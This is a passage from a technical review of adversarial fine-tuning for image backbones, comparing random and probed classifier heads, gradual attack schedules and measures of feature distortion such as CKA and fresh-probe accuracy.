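$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on the clean image, KL measures how much the attack changes the predicted probabilities, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that penalty. When the head is zero, the predictions for the clean and attacked images are identical, so the penalty has zero gradient, but the clean loss still pushes the head above zero. With $\beta=6$, the head in the example settles near 0.02, and the backbone starts to shift weight from the weak inputs to the strong one.

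The example is harsher than a real network because its head has only one feature to use, whereas a real backbone has hundreds that differ in robustness. Real models also often recover from a slow start, as the standard Swin-B did on Cars. The example shows that a clean probe can fail to protect the backbone, but not how often this happens.

### What the three explanations predict

The table sets out what each explanation implies for full adversarial fine-tuning of a standard backbone.

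| Explanation | Random head | Standard probe | Robust probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The random head does the damage | Most distortion and the worst result | Less distortion and a better result | Best result if it makes smaller errors under attack |
| The backbone must already be robust | Much worse than on a robust backbone | Little better than a random head | Little better than a random head, with no robustness to pass on |
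| Full-strength attacks come too early | Late adaptation or failure, unless the attack starts weak | Likely failure, unless the attack starts weak | Late adaptation or failure, unless the attack starts weak |

The standard CLIP ConvNeXt-B succeeded on Cars with a random initial head and a gradual attack, which is evidence against the strictest versions of the first two explanations.

The second explanation has stronger support when the backbone stays frozen. Hua and colleagues (2023) found that robust probes on standard backbones had almost no robust accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) also found that vulnerability on ImageNet strongly predicted vulnerability after linear probing on new tasks. For one self-supervised model, MoCoV3, attacks reduced performance by 54% on ImageNet and 56% after probing.

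Ngnawé and colleagues take the failure of the robust probes to mean that probing cannot provide a good starting point on a standard backbone. Neither group tested this by continuing training from the probes. The linear example supports the prediction for a constant attack but not for a gradual one, since even a small random head succeeds with a gradual attack.

The collapse after an abrupt switch from clean images to full-strength attacks favours the third explanation, but the clean stage in those runs had changed the backbone as well as the head, and clean training can itself affect robustness. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tracked this effect in a standard ViT-B, using 15-step PGD at 1/255. On Caltech256, robust accuracy rose to about 25% by around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. Clean accuracy reached about 90%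 within 1,000 steps.

The early rise in robustness is unsurprising, because a new head has to learn the classes before it can classify attacked images correctly. The later fall suggests that a long clean stage can leave a model easier to attack. Freezing the backbone may not prevent this, because Li and colleagues report the same rise and fall for all seven of their fine-tuning methods, including linear probing. The head alone can apparently come to rely on more fragile features, which would be a reason to stop a standard probe early.

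They explain the fall with a model similar to the example above, in which fine-tuning lets the classifier combine more weak inputs. The derivation does not support this explanation for full fine-tuning, which in the model only doubles every weight and so leaves every prediction unchanged. The measurements do not depend on the derivation.

Testing all three heads under both a constant and a gradual attack, with the same learning rates, would distinguish between the two explanations. If the random head is the main problem, probing should help under both attacks. If timing is the main problem, the differences between heads should mostly disappear under the gradual attack.

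The timing explanation also implies that when to raise the budget depends on whether the model has learned the task, not on how many epochs have passed. Ngnawé and colleagues tried an automatic schedule that starts raising the budget once clean validation accuracy levels off. For the standard Swin-B on Cars at 4/255, it reached 84.20% clean and 38.40% robust accuracy, compared with 84.70% and 43.20% for the fixed schedule. The automatic schedule keeps raising the budget until the end of training, so the model spends less time training at full strength. If a probe gives the model a head start on the task, the increase could begin earlier.

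### Telling distortion from required change

The simplest measure of feature change is the distance between an image's features before and after training, which Kumar and colleagues used in 2022. It shows how far the features moved but not whether they lost information. For example, doubling every feature gives a large distance, but a head with its weights halved would make exactly the same predictions.

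Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how a set of images is arranged in feature space. Let $F$ and $G$ hold the features before and after training, with one row per image and each column shifted to average zero. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(F,G)=\frac{\|G^\top F\|_F^2}{\|F^\top F\|_F\,\|G^\top G\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It equals 1 if the features differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale, and lower values mean that the arrangement has changed more. *BIRD* prints the two norms in the denominator squared, which must be a mistake, because identical features would then not generally score 1.

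Training a new probe after fine-tuning directly tests whether the backbone has lost information. One freezes the fine-tuned backbone, trains a new head on clean images and compares its accuracy with that of a probe on the original backbone. If the new probe does as well, the information is still there, even if the features have changed a lot. The test should include images unlike the training set or a different task.

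The linear example shows why one measure is not enough. Suppose adversarial fine-tuning removes the weak inputs from the feature and leaves the strong input with a weight of 1. The feature's size on a clean image falls from 6 to 1, so the distance is large. But CKA on clean images is exactly 1 because the feature still varies with the label in the same way, and a fresh probe still classifies every image correctly. On attacked images, the feature's sign changes from wrong to right.

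When an image has no strong input, the original feature could still identify its class from the weak inputs, but the new feature is zero, so a new probe can do no better than chance. A backbone with a second feature could avoid this loss by keeping the weak inputs there, and a robust head could give that feature zero weight. The class scores would then not depend on fragile inputs, as robustness requires, even though the backbone still encodes them.

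Measuring how much an attack moves the features can show whether training has made the necessary change. Nern and colleagues did this in 2022 with their sensitivity score, and *BIRD* uses a similar measure for image corruptions, the cosine similarity between the features of clean and corrupted images. If the sensitivity score falls while fresh-probe accuracy holds steady, that would suggest useful adaptation. If fresh-probe accuracy falls without any gain in robustness, the change looks more like distortion. It would also help to compare different starting heads at the same robust accuracy, because a more robust model may have needed more change.

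### How much change the head causes without an attack

To estimate how much the head and the attack each contribute, one would fine-tune from a random head and from a probed head, each with and without an attack, and measure how much the features change in all four runs. Published measurements on standard backbones cover only the two runs without an attack.

Trivedi and colleagues reported CKA for those two in 2023, using ResNet-50 backbones. The last column shows how much of the drop from a perfect score of 1 they avoided by linear probing first.

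| Dataset | CKA, random head | CKA, probed first | Drop removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.683 | 0.785 | 32% |
| DomainNet | 0.609 | 0.922 | 80% |
| Living-17 | 0.785 | 0.989 | 95% |

Probing prevented almost all of the feature change on Living-17 but only a third of it on CIFAR-10, where the features needed more adaptation. These figures probably overstate the head's effect, because LP-FT on DomainNet and Living-17 needed very low learning rates and frozen batch-normalisation parameters.

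The choice of measure also matters. Kumar and colleagues found that probing first reduced the distance features moved on CIFAR-10 by a factor of about 32, whereas the improvement in CKA here is modest. Different training settings may explain some of the difference between the two studies, but a large reduction in distance doesn't guarantee a similar improvement in CKA.

CKA also does not measure whether the remaining change is useful. On CIFAR-10, LP-FT with the VAT probe had almost the same CKA as plain LP-FT (0.784 against 0.785) but higher accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that the improvement did not come only from reducing distortion.

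In 2024, Tomihari and Sato used another measure called Fisher's discriminant ratio, which compares the separation between classes with the spread within them. In their language models, LP-FT separated the classes less well than ordinary fine-tuning on in-distribution data but better on out-of-distribution data. A model can therefore keep more of the features that are useful for other data even when it separates the classes less well on the training task.

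### The missing test on standard backbones

No paper on arXiv appears to test the two-stage recipe on a standard backbone or to measure how much such a backbone's features change during adversarial fine-tuning. A thesis, workshop paper or code repository might contain one of these experiments.

Each of the closest studies lacks something needed to answer this question. Trivedi and colleagues did not train on adversarial images, and none of the 1,440 training configurations in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* combines probing with full fine-tuning. Nern and colleagues computed sensitivity scores after probing, fine-tuning and LP-FT, but only for robust backbones trained further on clean images.

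The LP-FT runs in *BIRD* also used only clean images from the new task, and the backbones had been trained to resist corruptions, not attacks. Probing first did not help consistently. With MobileNetV2, it lowered average accuracy on clean and corrupted images from 51.12% to 47.56% in transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, but raised it from 20.66% to 23.52% in transfer from CIFAR-100 to TinyImageNet.

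*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tunes a standard ViT-B on "adversarial" images that contain blur or random noise, not perturbations chosen to fool the model. Training on one kind of corruption improved accuracy on that kind but not on the other, and accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images barely changed. Because blur and noise do not adapt to the head, the experiment cannot show what happens when an attack targets a newly probed head.

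Xing and colleagues come closer to testing whether limiting feature change helps under a real attack. When they adversarially fine-tuned a standard CLIP model at 1/255, adding penalties on the features and class scores of attacked images raised average robustness across the new datasets further, to 38.39%. But they applied the two penalties together, so the result does not isolate the effect of the feature penalty.
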